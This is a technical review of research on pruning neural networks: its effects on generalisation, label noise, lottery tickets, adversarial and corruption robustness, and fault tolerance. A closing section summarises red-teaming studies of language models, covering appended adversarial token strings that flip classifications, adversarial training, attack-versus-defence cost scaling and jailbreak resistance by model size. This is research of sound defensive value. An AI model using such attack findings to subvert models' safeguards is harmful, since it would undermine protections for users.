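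The pruned versions had the same number of parameters and all trained for 325 passes, so neither size nor extra training can explain the differences in accuracy between them. But the differences were small. Removing the smallest filters of ResNet18 in small steps gave a final accuracy of 87.65%, and removing the largest in big steps gave 88.03%, while repeated runs of the same version typically varied by about a quarter of a percentage point.

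Pruned networks might still beat unpruned ones because they are smaller. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues set the largest filters of VGG11 to zero for only 50 batches of training images, about an eighth of a pass through the training data, and then let them train again. The final accuracy was almost the same as with permanent removal. Deleting the returned filters at the end of training caused a marked drop in accuracy, which showed that the network was using them again. Adding random noise to the filters, without removing any, also raised accuracy substantially when the noise continued for about three passes.

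So in these networks the benefit did not depend on having fewer parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that pruning works like dropout, forcing the remaining filters to adapt to the loss of the others and making the network depend less on any particular feature. Consistent with this, the networks pruned with more instability ended up flatter, and the flatter networks generalised better, as in the survey by Jiang and colleagues. Neither result shows that flatness causes better generalisation.

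Too much disturbance lowers test accuracy. When the team removed 59% of ResNet18's parameters instead of 46%, removing the largest filters in big steps gave 87.48% accuracy, less than removing the smallest. The main experiments left out weight decay and altered copies of the images, partly because the effect of pruning is easier to see without them. With both in place, an unpruned ResNet18 reached 94.35%, compared with 94.25% after removing 6% of the filters in each layer and 94.41% after removing 10%. A network that is already well regularised therefore has little to gain from this kind of disturbance.

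### Extra training and wrong labels

Jin and colleagues separated the effects of two other parts of the pruning cycle, retraining and removing weights. They pruned five networks with learning-rate rewinding, on datasets from MNIST to ImageNet. They compared the results with the full network, trained unpruned for as long on the same repeated schedule, and with a series of narrower networks, each 80% as wide as the last, trained from scratch for the usual time. They ran every experiment three times, both with the original labels and with a random share of them changed to wrong ones.

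The table shows test error for VGG-16, a larger relative of VGG11, on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the error at the best sparsity and the best width.

| Wrong labels | Full network | Full network, extra training | Pruned | Narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| 15% | 17.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| 60% | 62.7% | 59.5% | 25.3% | 26.8% |

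With the original labels, extra training alone gave almost all of the benefit of pruning, while narrowing the network gave none. In four of the five networks, the full network with extra training did at least as well as the best pruned one, even when Jin and colleagues tried other ways of choosing which weights to remove. The exception was a small digit classifier trained without regularisation, where pruning with weight rewinding reached 1.5% error and extra training reached 1.8%.

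With many wrong labels, the result reverses. Extra training hardly helps, and both ways of reducing the number of weights cut the error by more than half when 60% of the labels are wrong. An error of 25% is possible with so many wrong labels because they are spread over nine other classes. 40% of cat images are still labelled "cat", and each wrong label appears on fewer than 7% of them, so a network that learns only the common pattern will answer correctly.

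The training losses show that the pruned networks largely stopped fitting the wrong labels but kept most of their fit to the other labels. The loss on an image is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label. With 15% of the labels wrong, the full VGG-16 had an average loss of 0.06 on the wrongly labelled images, which corresponds to a typical probability of 94% for the wrong label. Pruning raised this loss to 3.28, which corresponds to about 4%. On the other images, the loss rose much less, from 0.03 to 0.31.

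This is the strongest support for the size-reduction hypothesis, and the effect is not specific to pruning. When Jin and colleagues gave pruned and narrower networks the same amount of training, they had similar test errors on noisy data. Removing weights at random did better than removing the smallest ones in 9 of 13 experiments with wrong labels. On ImageNet with 15% wrong labels, the best narrower network had an error of 24.8%, compared with about 26% for both the pruned network and the full network with extra training.

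But a network doesn't have to be small to ignore wrong labels. The team also trained a full-size VGG-16 on only the images whose labels the pruned network had reproduced. With 60% of the labels wrong, its test error was 17.8%, well below the pruned network's. The large network generalised better once the harmful examples were removed, although the team had to prune a network first to find them.

The two studies agree that when the labels are mostly right, the benefit of pruning doesn't come from making the network smaller. They attribute it to different effects, both of which could be real. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the length of training fixed and found a benefit from the disturbance that pruning causes. Jin and colleagues let the network train for much longer and found that the longer training was enough.

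### Lottery tickets

If 90% of a trained network's weights are dispensable, it seems wasteful to train them. Before 2018, people who trained a pruned network from new random weights usually found that it learned less well than the original. Frankle and Carbin avoided this problem by training a network, removing its smallest weights and resetting each remaining weight to its value before training. They then trained this smaller network, pruned it again and repeated the process.

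Many of the resulting networks matched the original's test accuracy in the same number of training steps or fewer. Frankle and Carbin called these networks winning tickets. Their lottery ticket hypothesis holds that every large network with random starting weights contains one, a small set of connections whose starting values happen to let it learn well.

Their fully connected MNIST network began with 266,000 weights. When pruned to 21% of those weights, it reached its lowest validation error 38% sooner than the full network. It still matched the full network's accuracy with about 3.6% of the weights left, after about 15 rounds of pruning. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, accuracy fell below the full network's with 21% of the weights left.

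This comparison is further evidence against a simple effect of size. The two versions had the same number of weights in the same places and trained for the same number of steps, but only one improved on the full network. The winning tickets' weights also moved further during training than other weights did, so they did not simply start close to their final values.

The results were weaker in deeper networks. At the usual learning rate, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in VGG-19, a network of 20 million weights. They found some after adding a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from zero. Their version of ResNet18 needed both a warm-up and a lower learning rate. They also confirmed another group's finding that VGG-19 can be pruned by up to 80%, given new random weights and still match the original network. The original starting values mattered only after heavier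 pruning.

A winning ticket shows that a small network can be enough, but finding one starts with training the large network. In these experiments the search took 15 or more rounds of training, repeated over several trials, so Frankle and Carbin did not attempt ImageNet. Pruning only once takes less computation, but the smallest winning tickets found that way were larger than those found by repeated pruning.

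They also suggested why training might need the surplus weights, though they did not test the explanation. A larger network contains many more possible subnetworks, so it is more likely to include a good one. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 connections out of 100, and about 1,300 times as many ways to choose 10 out of 200. If this is right, finding a network's final function through training can require far more weights than representing it.

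Other researchers have tried to choose before training which connections to keep, for example by estimating how much each one affects the loss. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) review this work in *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably*. They report that some of the methods find only the right number of weights to keep in each layer, not which ones. They also describe a more extreme result: pruning a wide, random ResNet-50 without training its weights produced a network as accurate on ImageNet as a trained ResNet-34. Finding such a subnetwork is computationally hard in general.

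In *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still listed efficiency and scalability as open issues. They added that the field had no agreed experimental set-up, which makes methods hard to compare.

### When pruning raises test error

Jin and colleagues used validation images to choose the best sparsity, so their results show pruning at its most helpful. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, looked at the whole range. They scrambled 20%, 40% or 80% of the labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, removed 20% of the remaining weights per round, and recorded accuracy at the end of each retraining. As sparsity rose, the networks went through four phases:

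- At low sparsity, training and test accuracy stayed close to those of the full network.
- Near the point where the network could only just fit its training labels, test accuracy fell, even while training accuracy was still high.
- At higher sparsity, usually above 90%, the network could no longer fit the wrong labels, and test accuracy rose, often far above where it began.
- At extreme sparsity, the network lost the useful patterns too, and both accuracies collapsed.

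As pruning continues, test error rises, falls and rises again. The first rise and the fall are ordinary double descent in reverse, since pruning takes a large network back through the interpolation threshold.

With more label noise, a network needs more weights to fit the wrong labels, so the harmful phase begins at a lower sparsity. The best results, however, generally come at a higher sparsity as noise increases. The pattern appeared whether He and colleagues removed weights by size, by their effect on the loss or at random, and with every retraining method they tried.

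The pattern has limited practical importance because it was not clearly visible without added label noise, and the harmful phase shrank to a slight dip when the researchers recorded each network's best test accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy. Early stopping similarly reduced the peaks in the width sweeps.

They also tested whether pruning helps by leading a network to a flat region of the loss. They took highly sparse networks that had done well, restored the missing weights at zero and continued training in small steps. If pruning had led the networks to a flat region, they should have stayed near it and kept their accuracy. Instead they moved away and overfitted badly. Bartoldson and colleagues had let pruned filters return without losing the benefit, but their labels were mostly correct. When many labels are wrong, the weights apparently have to stay removed, because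 the network uses them to memorise the errors as soon as they return.

He and colleagues suggest that test accuracy depends on how far training moves the weights from their starting values. In the MNIST network with 20% label noise, this distance peaked at about the sparsity where test accuracy was lowest. The match was poorer in the CIFAR networks. He and colleagues also point out that rescaling the weights can change the distance without changing the network's outputs.

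Label noise can also cancel the advantage of a winning ticket. Networks with new random starting values went through the same phases at lower sparsities. They were therefore more accurate than the supposed winning ticket at some sparsities, where they had already begun to improve and it was still in its harmful phase.

### A theorem on pruning before training

Yang and colleagues prove that pruning can either help or ruin a network in a simple theoretical setting where every label is correct. Each input has two halves, each with d numbers. One half contains a signal, a single non-zero number whose position gives the class, and the other half is random noise. The network has one hidden layer with m units for each class. Pruning takes place before training, keeping each weight with probability p and permanently removing the rest.

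After pruning, a unit receives the signal at full strength if it keeps its weight on the signal's position, and not at all otherwise. The noise is spread over all d positions, so pruning reduces its length to about √p of the original. If the network keeps a quarter of its weights (p = 0.25), the noise reaching a unit is half as long. The network can still learn as long as enough units keep the signal. With 100 units per class, the chance that all of them lose it is about 1 in 38,000 if the network keeps a tenth of its weights, but 37% if it keeps a hundredth.

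For mild pruning, where p is at least of order (log d)/m, the theorem says that with high probability training brings the training loss below a small target ε, and that

test loss ≤ O(Kε) + exp(−n²/p)

where K is the number of classes and n the number of training examples. The second term gets smaller as p falls, so the bound improves with more pruning. But this term is already negligible without any pruning. Even with ten examples and p = 1, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The theorem therefore shows the direction of the effect and gives no reason to expect a noticeable gain. It also needs the signal to sit in a single position. If the signal were spread evenly over all d positions, pruning would weaken it as much as the noise.

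Yang and colleagues prove that when pruning is heavy enough, training can still bring the training loss close to zero, but the network does so by memorising the noise in each example, and it does no better than random guessing on new inputs. The version of Occam's razor that Hassibi and colleagues used would lead us to choose this network over the full one, because it has fewer weights and both fit the training data almost perfectly, but only the full network generalises.

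## Pruning experiments that measure fragility

If surplus weights make a network fragile, as claim 5 assumes, a pruned network should withstand attacks better than the network it came from. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) lists five early tests of this. Two teams, including Guo and colleagues (2018), reported that pruned networks were at least as robust to adversarial attacks as unpruned ones, while three reported that they were less robust.

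*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) explains how compactness can itself make a network easier to attack. It studies structured compressibility, in which a few units or directions account for most of what a layer computes.

### How a compact layer can become sensitive

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, each with its own stretching factor, called a singular value. The largest singular value is the most the matrix can stretch any input, so it is the matrix's Lipschitz constant. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, one can drop the rest and store a much smaller description of a matrix that behaves nearly the same way.

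The Frobenius norm of a weight matrix measures the overall size of its weights. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. If the norm stays the same while a few directions account for more of that sum, their singular values must grow, so the matrix's output changes faster along those directions.

If a layer has a 100 × 100 weight matrix with a Frobenius norm of 10, its squared singular values add up to 100. When all 100 singular values are equal, each is 1, and the layer never enlarges a change to its input. When only four are nonzero and those four are equal, each is 5, because 4 × 25 = 100. This compact layer is more sensitive to attack, because an attacker can choose a change along one of the four corresponding input directions, and that change grows fivefold. Random noise typically grows no more than before, because only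 about a fifth of its length lies along those four directions. The layer multiplies that fifth by 5 and removes the rest.

Arora and colleagues used the same geometry to explain why trained networks damp random noise and compress well. The property that improves a network's generalisation bound can therefore also leave a few directions in which an attacker's perturbations are very effective.

To state this in general, suppose the k largest singular values account for all but a share s of the sum of singular values, and the k-th largest is 1 − β times the largest. For a matrix with h rows and h columns,

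largest stretch ≤ ((1 − s)/(1 − β)) · (√h/k) · Frobenius norm

When all 100 singular values in the example are equal, this gives 1, which is exact. When four carry everything, it gives 25, five times the true value, because one step of the proof allows for 100 nonzero singular values instead of four. A rising upper limit does not prove that the stretch itself rises, so a lower limit in the paper's appendix is more telling:

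largest stretch ≥ √((1 − h·s²)/k) · Frobenius norm

This gives exactly 5 in the example with four directions, but it requires the sum to be strongly concentrated in the largest singular values. With h = 100, it gives no information once the smaller singular values hold a tenth of the sum.

Barsbey and colleagues prove similar limits for layers in which a few units have much larger incoming weights than the others, which makes the weak units easy to prune. To combine the layers, they multiply the layers' largest stretches together and correct for how well the directions line up. Without the correction, the limit would be too pessimistic, because one layer's most stretched output direction need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. This gives a limit on how much an attack can raise the loss. In small digit classifiers of varying compressibility, the limit was about ten times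 the actual rise in loss, but the two had a correlation of 0.947.

The argument assumes that the overall size of the weights stays the same. Deleting some directions does not by itself increase the stretch along the others. If we keep only four of the matrix's 100 equal singular values, its maximum stretch is still 1, and its Frobenius norm falls from 10 to 2. The stretch rises to 5 only if further training restores the norm to 10. Training may well do this, because fewer directions then have to carry enough signal to separate the classes.

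### Experiments on compressible networks

Barsbey and colleagues mostly made networks compressible by adding a penalty during training, and attacked them before removing anything. They began with a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 400 units. They penalised the sum of the singular values and rescaled the first layer at every step to keep its Frobenius norm fixed. As they strengthened the penalty, the network could lose more of its singular values without losing accuracy, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply.

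A further experiment tested whether attacks used the steep directions. In a comparison of two CIFAR-10 networks, attacks on the ordinary one used all of its 20 strongest directions, while attacks on the compressible one concentrated on a few. On one image, PGD settled on the steepest direction within six steps. An attack with access only to the network's scores, not its weights, also found such directions but needed about 200 steps.

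The pattern held in convolutional networks trained with ordinary weight decay instead of a fixed norm. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a penalty concentrated the weights in a few filters without shrinking them overall. Robustness rose slightly at first and then fell. VGG16 showed no initial rise.

They then fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a penalty that pushes the weights of whole units towards zero. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

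| Penalty strength | ViT on CIFAR-10: accuracy | ViT: under attack | Swin on house numbers: accuracy | Swin: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The strongest penalty reduced the Swin transformer's ordinary test accuracy by only 1.4 points but reduced its accuracy under attack by 30 points. Measuring only ordinary test accuracy would have missed nearly all of the harm.

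Adversarial training made networks more robust at every level of compressibility, but the more compressible ones were still less robust than the others, by about the same proportion as before. The weakness also carried over to new tasks. The team trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer on CIFAR-10. The more compressible the network had been on CIFAR-100, the less robust it was on CIFAR-10.

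Another experiment separates the effect of concentration from that of the weights' overall size. A universal adversarial example is a single alteration that fools a network on many images. When the team increased the Frobenius norm without adding a penalty, networks became more vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones. When they increased compressibility, networks became more vulnerable to both. One would expect this if compressible networks have a few steep directions that all images share.

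These experiments vary a penalty, which may affect a network in ways other than making it compressible. The team partly dealt with this by using several methods, including layers built from the start as products of thinner matrices. They also raised the learning rate, which improved robustness, but the benefit soon disappeared once the rate began to concentrate the weights in a few units.

Finally, they pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet18s, one with the penalty and one without. The penalised network never matched the unpruned, unpenalised one at any level of pruning, either in ordinary accuracy or under attack. But its accuracy fell much less with pruning, so it was the better of the two at high sparsity. Making a network compressible thus leaves it somewhat less robust before pruning but more robust after heavy pruning, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how small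 the network has to be. When the team instead pruned an unpenalised network and fine-tuned it, accuracy under attack fell much faster than ordinary accuracy as sparsity rose, even if the fine-tuning was adversarial.

The theory also suggests some remedies:

- Choose how much to prune from each layer by the share of its weight that would be lost, instead of removing the same fraction of filters everywhere.
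- During training, discourage large differences among the strongest filters, so that no single one dominates.
- Discourage the steep directions of neighbouring layers from lining up.

The first two measures together improved ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack in pruned networks, and the third improved robustness in a separate test. Barsbey and colleagues doubt that such measures can remove the problem entirely. They recommend combining moderate pruning with other compression methods, such as storing the network's weights with fewer bits or distilling it into a smaller network.

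### Pruning with robustness as the goal

Ordinary pruning methods choose which weights to remove without regard to adversarial attacks, so some researchers have combined pruning with adversarial training. Ye and colleagues asked in the title of a 2019 paper whether one must choose between adversarial robustness and model compression. Liebenwein and colleagues count that paper among the studies that found pruned networks less robust.

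HYDRA, which Sehwag and colleagues introduced in 2020, chooses which weights to keep based on robustness. According to *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), HYDRA starts from an adversarially trained network, freezes the weights and gives each one an importance score, initially in proportion to its size. At each step, it keeps only the highest-scoring weights, attacks the resulting network and measures its loss on the attacked images. It then adjusts the scores to lower that loss.

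A weight is either kept or pruned, so a tiny change in its score usually has no effect and the true gradient is zero. HYDRA therefore adjusts each score as if the network responded smoothly to it. After the search, HYDRA continues adversarial training on the remaining weights. A later method, HARP, also learns how much to prune from each layer.

This search is unstable because small changes in the scores can swap many weights in or out. S2AP can be added to either method. It first shifts the scores, within a small limit, in the direction that most increases the loss, and then updates them from there. This favours selections that still work when the scores move a little. Piras and colleagues tested it with the full AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8/255. These are their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

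| Weights removed | HYDRA: accuracy | HYDRA: under attack | HYDRA with S2AP: under attack | HARP: accuracy | HARP: under attack | HARP with S2AP: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.7% | 47.6% | 48.3% | 81.3% | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| 90% | 80.9% | 46.8% | 47.3% | 81.6% | 49.5% | 50.3% |
| 95% | 80.8% | 43.0% | 44.2% | 82.9% | 48.3% | 49.5% |
| 99% | 80.5% | 36.1% | 37.2% | 80.7% | 42.2% | 43.0% |

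S2AP adds between 0.5 and 1.3 points. The gains for HYDRA are no larger than the standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.4 points, but those for HARP are clearer. S2AP also changes the fine-tuning by training the remaining weights to withstand small harmful shifts, so these comparisons do not show how much of the gain comes from choosing better weights.

Sparsity has a larger effect than S2AP. Between 80% and 99% sparsity, HYDRA's ordinary accuracy hardly changes, but its accuracy under attack falls by more than 11 points, while HARP's falls by less than 7. Choosing weights carefully can therefore preserve a good deal of robustness at extreme sparsity, but these methods only limit the loss and do not produce the improvement that claim 5 predicts.

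It is also unclear how much adversarial pruning methods improve on simpler ones. *Adversarial Pruning*, a 2025 survey and benchmark by Piras and others, compared many of these methods. Barsbey and colleagues cite it as evidence that the methods bring only marginal benefits over plain pruning by weight magnitude.

To see why some of these methods work, they also measured the largest stretch of each layer in networks pruned with HARP and with grouped kernel pruning. Both methods kept it lower than standard pruning did. Neither method is designed to do this, and grouped kernel pruning involves no adversarial training. The finding fits the theory that pruning harms robustness by creating steep directions, though it comes from one architecture and one dataset.

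### A theorem that pruning cannot hurt

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all of this. It studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The networks control simulated robots, and an attacker can alter what a network observes by up to ε, but not the robot's true position or speed.

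They prove that

reward lost to the best attack ≤ C · L · ε

where the reward is a total over time in which later rewards count for less, C depends on the task and on how much randomness there is in the actions, and L is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. To calculate L when the units have a slope of at most 1, they take the smaller of two numbers for each layer and multiply the results together. One number is the Frobenius norm. The other is the square root of the largest row sum times the largest column sum, ignoring minus signs. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase either number, so pruning individual weights cannot increase L.

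The proof is correct, but it concerns an upper limit on sensitivity, which can fall while sensitivity itself rises. For example, a layer with weights 1 and 1 in the first row and 1 and −1 in the second stretches every input by a factor of 1.41, and the limit on this stretch is 2. Pruning the −1 lowers the limit to 1.73 but raises the largest stretch to 1.62, because the negative weight had been cancelling part of the effect of the others.

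The guarantee is also far too loose to be informative for the robots. With the experiments' settings, C is about 79,000 times the largest possible reward for a single step. Two policies' total rewards cannot differ by more than 200 times that single-step reward, so the bound is informative only if L · ε is below about 0.0025. For one of the robots, ε = 0.075, so L would have to be below 0.034, and a network with such a small slope would barely respond to its observations. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and give a tighter one based on local slopes, but pruning can make the tighter bound worse.

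The theorem applies to a fixed set of weights, but training after pruning can enlarge the weights that remain. It also limits only the reward lost to an attack, not the reward that remains. A network with no weights loses no reward to an attack because it ignores its observations, but it is useless as a controller. The paper accounts for this with a second bound, which adds a term for the performance lost through pruning.

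This theorem is therefore compatible with the limits described by Barsbey and colleagues. Deleting weights lowers the Frobenius norm, which tightens the guarantee for the robots, whereas their paper covers the case where the norm stays the same and a few directions come to dominate.

The experiments pruned networks gradually during training and tested four kinds of attack on three simulated robots, with five training runs for each setting. Hopper, a one-legged robot, became more robust up to about 40% sparsity, while HalfCheetah kept its ordinary performance up to about 70%. The two-legged Walker2d became more robust at first, but its robustness collapsed beyond 50%.

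For each robot and each of four pruning methods, the team picked the sparsity with the best combined performance with and without attacks. At that sparsity, average reward under attack was 13% to 37% above the unpruned baseline in 11 of the 12 cases. Results varied widely between runs, though. In a table of the worst of the five runs, the pruned networks beat the unpruned baseline in only 3 of 12 cases. With the most common method, removing the smallest weights, the worst runs for Walker2d reached only about half the baseline. The experiments show that moderate pruning can improve robustness on average, even in networks already trained to resist attacks, but they do not rule out that it can also do harm.

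### Losses that average accuracy hides

Unusual inputs can also occur without an attacker. Liebenwein and colleagues defined a network's prune potential as how far it can be pruned before its accuracy falls below that of the original. They measured this separately on ordinary test images and on images with random noise or changes in weather, brightness or contrast.

The distinction matters because a network can have several prune potentials. Suppose a network keeps its full accuracy on clear photographs until 85% of its weights are removed, but starts to lose accuracy on foggy ones at 40%. Someone who tests it only on clear photographs will remove 85% of the weights and unknowingly make it less accurate on foggy ones.

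The experiments used several image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a network that labels the parts of a picture. They followed the usual cycle of pruning and retraining, with four ways of choosing which weights or filters to remove. Two of these measured how strongly the network used each weight on sample images.

The prune potential varied greatly across kinds of image. A pruned network could match the original on ordinary test images but be much more brittle on altered ones. This was true even when training included measures to make the network robust, although these restored some of what the network lost through pruning.

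Miller and colleagues found a linear relationship between networks' accuracy on ordinary images and their accuracy on shifted ones. A pruned network that matches the original on ordinary images but does worse on shifted ones has dropped below that line, though the line was already a poor fit when the shift was random noise in each pixel.

The pruned networks kept much of the original networks' way of classifying images but lost some of their tolerance for unusual ones. To compare how networks classify, the team took 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images and removed the least informative pixels one by one until only a tenth were left. They then showed the remaining pixels to other networks. In this test, and in a comparison of responses to noise, a pruned network was more similar to the network it came from than to an unpruned one trained separately.

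These results also weaken the argument that prunable weights are surplus. A weight that makes no difference on ordinary test images may still help on foggy ones. The researchers advise against any pruning if the data may change in unforeseen ways, and recommend full pruning only if training and pruning can account for every change. They also recommend retraining on altered copies of the images.

Average accuracy can hide the harm done by pruning even when the data source stays the same. Hooker and colleagues (2019) examined the effects of pruning on individual images and found that accuracy falls most on rare examples. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images show an unusual type of object, and pruning cuts accuracy on those from 80% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, and a small gain on common images would offset that drop.

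Diffenderfer and colleagues, by contrast, reported that some pruning methods improve accuracy on corrupted images. Both findings can be true, because Liebenwein and colleagues tested only methods that alternate pruning with retraining. Their results therefore do not show that every sparse network must be worse on shifted data, only that test accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether a particular one is.

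### Faulty weights

A network can also fail because its weights change after training. On some specialised chips, a defect can leave a weight permanently stuck at zero. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) simulated such defects in a small convolutional network for MNIST digits. They trained the network adversarially, removed its smallest weights, retrained it and then set a growing, randomly chosen share of the remaining weights to zero.

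The table shows averages over five runs, with standard deviations where they are large. The attacks used PGD and could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

| Weights pruned | No faults: accuracy | No faults: under attack | 40% faults: accuracy | 40% faults: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 91.2% | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 98.4% | 92.3% | 80.9% ± 13.8 | 71.1% ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 91.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
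| 60% | 98.4% | 92.3% | 89.1% ± 7.0 | 79.0% ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 98.3% | 89.6% | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

In networks without faults, pruning made little difference to accuracy or to robustness under attack. With 40% of the remaining weights stuck at zero, networks with 40% or 60% of their weights pruned did best on average, and the unpruned and most heavily pruned networks did worst. With 80% of the remaining weights stuck at zero, every network performed close to chance.

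Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning did not significantly increase sensitivity to faults. But with only five runs and such large variation, the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect in either direction. For example, the unpruned network's average of 70.4% has a standard error of about 14 points.

A stuck weight is like a pruned weight, except that it occurs at random and nobody retrains the network afterwards. The network still classified 98.3% of digits correctly after 80% of its weights were pruned and it was retrained. Removing 40% of the remaining weights at random then cut this to 72.4%. A network's accuracy after careful pruning and retraining is therefore a poor guide to how well it tolerates random damage.

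Adversarial training made this network more robust to altered images but less robust to altered weights, and its effect on fault tolerance was clearer than that of pruning. Adversarially trained networks began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinarily trained ones, and the difference became marked once more than 20% of the weights were stuck. Dangarikar and Merkel cite an earlier study that found a similar effect in fully connected networks. They suggest that adversarial training places the boundary between classes so precisely that damaged weights easily disrupt it, but they did not test this.

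### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict comes from how researchers make a network sparse. The standard penalty for removing whole units also shrinks the weights that remain, which lowers the Frobenius norm. When Barsbey and colleagues used it in ResNet18, robustness rose at very low penalties, then fell at higher ones as the remaining weight became concentrated in a few units. Testing only those low penalties would have suggested that compactness improves robustness. This may also explain why Jordao and Pedrini (2021), whose work Dangarikar and Merkel summarise, found that removing whole structures from ordinarily trained networks improved their robustness.

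The degree of sparsity also matters when pruning individual weights. Barsbey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Feng and colleagues, which found that moderate sparsity improved robustness, but excessive sparsity reduced it by leaving large differences between the strongest and weakest directions. Dangarikar and Merkel also summarise work by Wang and colleagues, who found that heavy pruning of the smallest weights preserved ordinary accuracy but substantially reduced robustness. The threshold varies, though. HYDRA lost much of its robustness between 90% and 99% sparsity, while Walker2d's controller failed soon after 50%.

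The effect of pruning individual weights rather than whole units also depends on the kind of attack. Suppose a unit has 100 incoming weights whose squares add up to 1. If the weights are all equal, each is 0.1, and an attacker who can change every input by 0.01 can shift the unit's total by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the same attacker can shift the total by only 0.01, so the sparse unit is ten times less sensitive. But if the attacker can instead move the input a Euclidean distance of 0.01, the largest possible shift is 0.01 in both cases.

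Barsbey and colleagues found the same contrast in trained networks. During training, they strengthened a penalty on individual weights, either alone or together with a penalty that concentrates weight in a few units or directions. Strengthening the penalty on individual weights could offset the harm from concentrating weight in a few units, when the attacks limited the change to each pixel. It had no such benefit when they concentrated weight in a few directions and used attacks that limited the total length of the change.

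## Evidence from language models

Most of the networks discussed so far are image classifiers trained for many passes over one small dataset. A language model can have hundreds of billions of weights, and during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it is typically trained on each piece of text only once. This makes overfitting hard to observe. The model's error on a new passage measures how well it generalises, so training and test error are almost equal. Claim 1 in its original form applies mainly to models trained repeatedly on the same data, such as those of Kim and colleagues, which overfitted until the researchers increased the weight decay.

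Size is also hard to vary by itself. The models in a commercial family often differ in the amount of text they trained on as well as in size, and most are trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If the larger model is harder to fool, the reason could be its extra weights, its extra text or its safety training. The Pythia family, built for research, avoids some of this problem because all its models trained on the same text of about 300 billion tokens. But the amount of text per parameter still varies with size, from about 21,000 tokens in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, to 25 in the largest, which has 12 billion.

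### Size and altered inputs

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on six binary classification tasks, such as recognising spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and deciding which of two words is longer. They then added a short string of tokens to each text to try to change the model's answer. They counted only examples the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that ordinary errors weren't counted as fragility.

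The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the word-length task. A second family, Qwen2.5, gave similarly mixed results between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. These experiments don't support the old view that extra weights make a network fragile, or a general rule that they protect it.

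The Pythia models provide another counterexample to claim 4. The smallest and largest both classified at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly, but an attack that used a millionth as much computation as pretraining could make them misclassify about half of the emails they had got right.

Adversarial training improved robustness much more consistently than increasing model size did. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted alterations to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each round required more. Larger models that started out more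 robust kept their advantage but did not increase it.

Larger models did better when the attack changed. On the spam task, large models trained against attack strings at the end of a text also learned to resist most strings placed nine tenths of the way through, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. For each Pythia model on the spam task, they measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time after the defender had spent a given amount on adversarial training. The relation was roughly

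attack cost ∝ (defence cost)^s

with s below 1 at every size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled their spending would force the attacker to spend only 1.41 times as much. The attacker therefore gains if both sides double their spending. But attacking larger models cost more for the same defence cost, so if that trend continued, defence would eventually become cheaper than attack. This is an extrapolation well beyond the sizes they tested.

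The clearest benefit of size in their study came from a separate test of whether Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests. These models had already gone through safety training, and the researchers suspect that larger models learn more from each safety example. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that training details mattered more than size across 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) found that larger models tended to give harmful answers less often (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12), but this is weak evidence because it comes from seven models and an unvalidated automatic judge.

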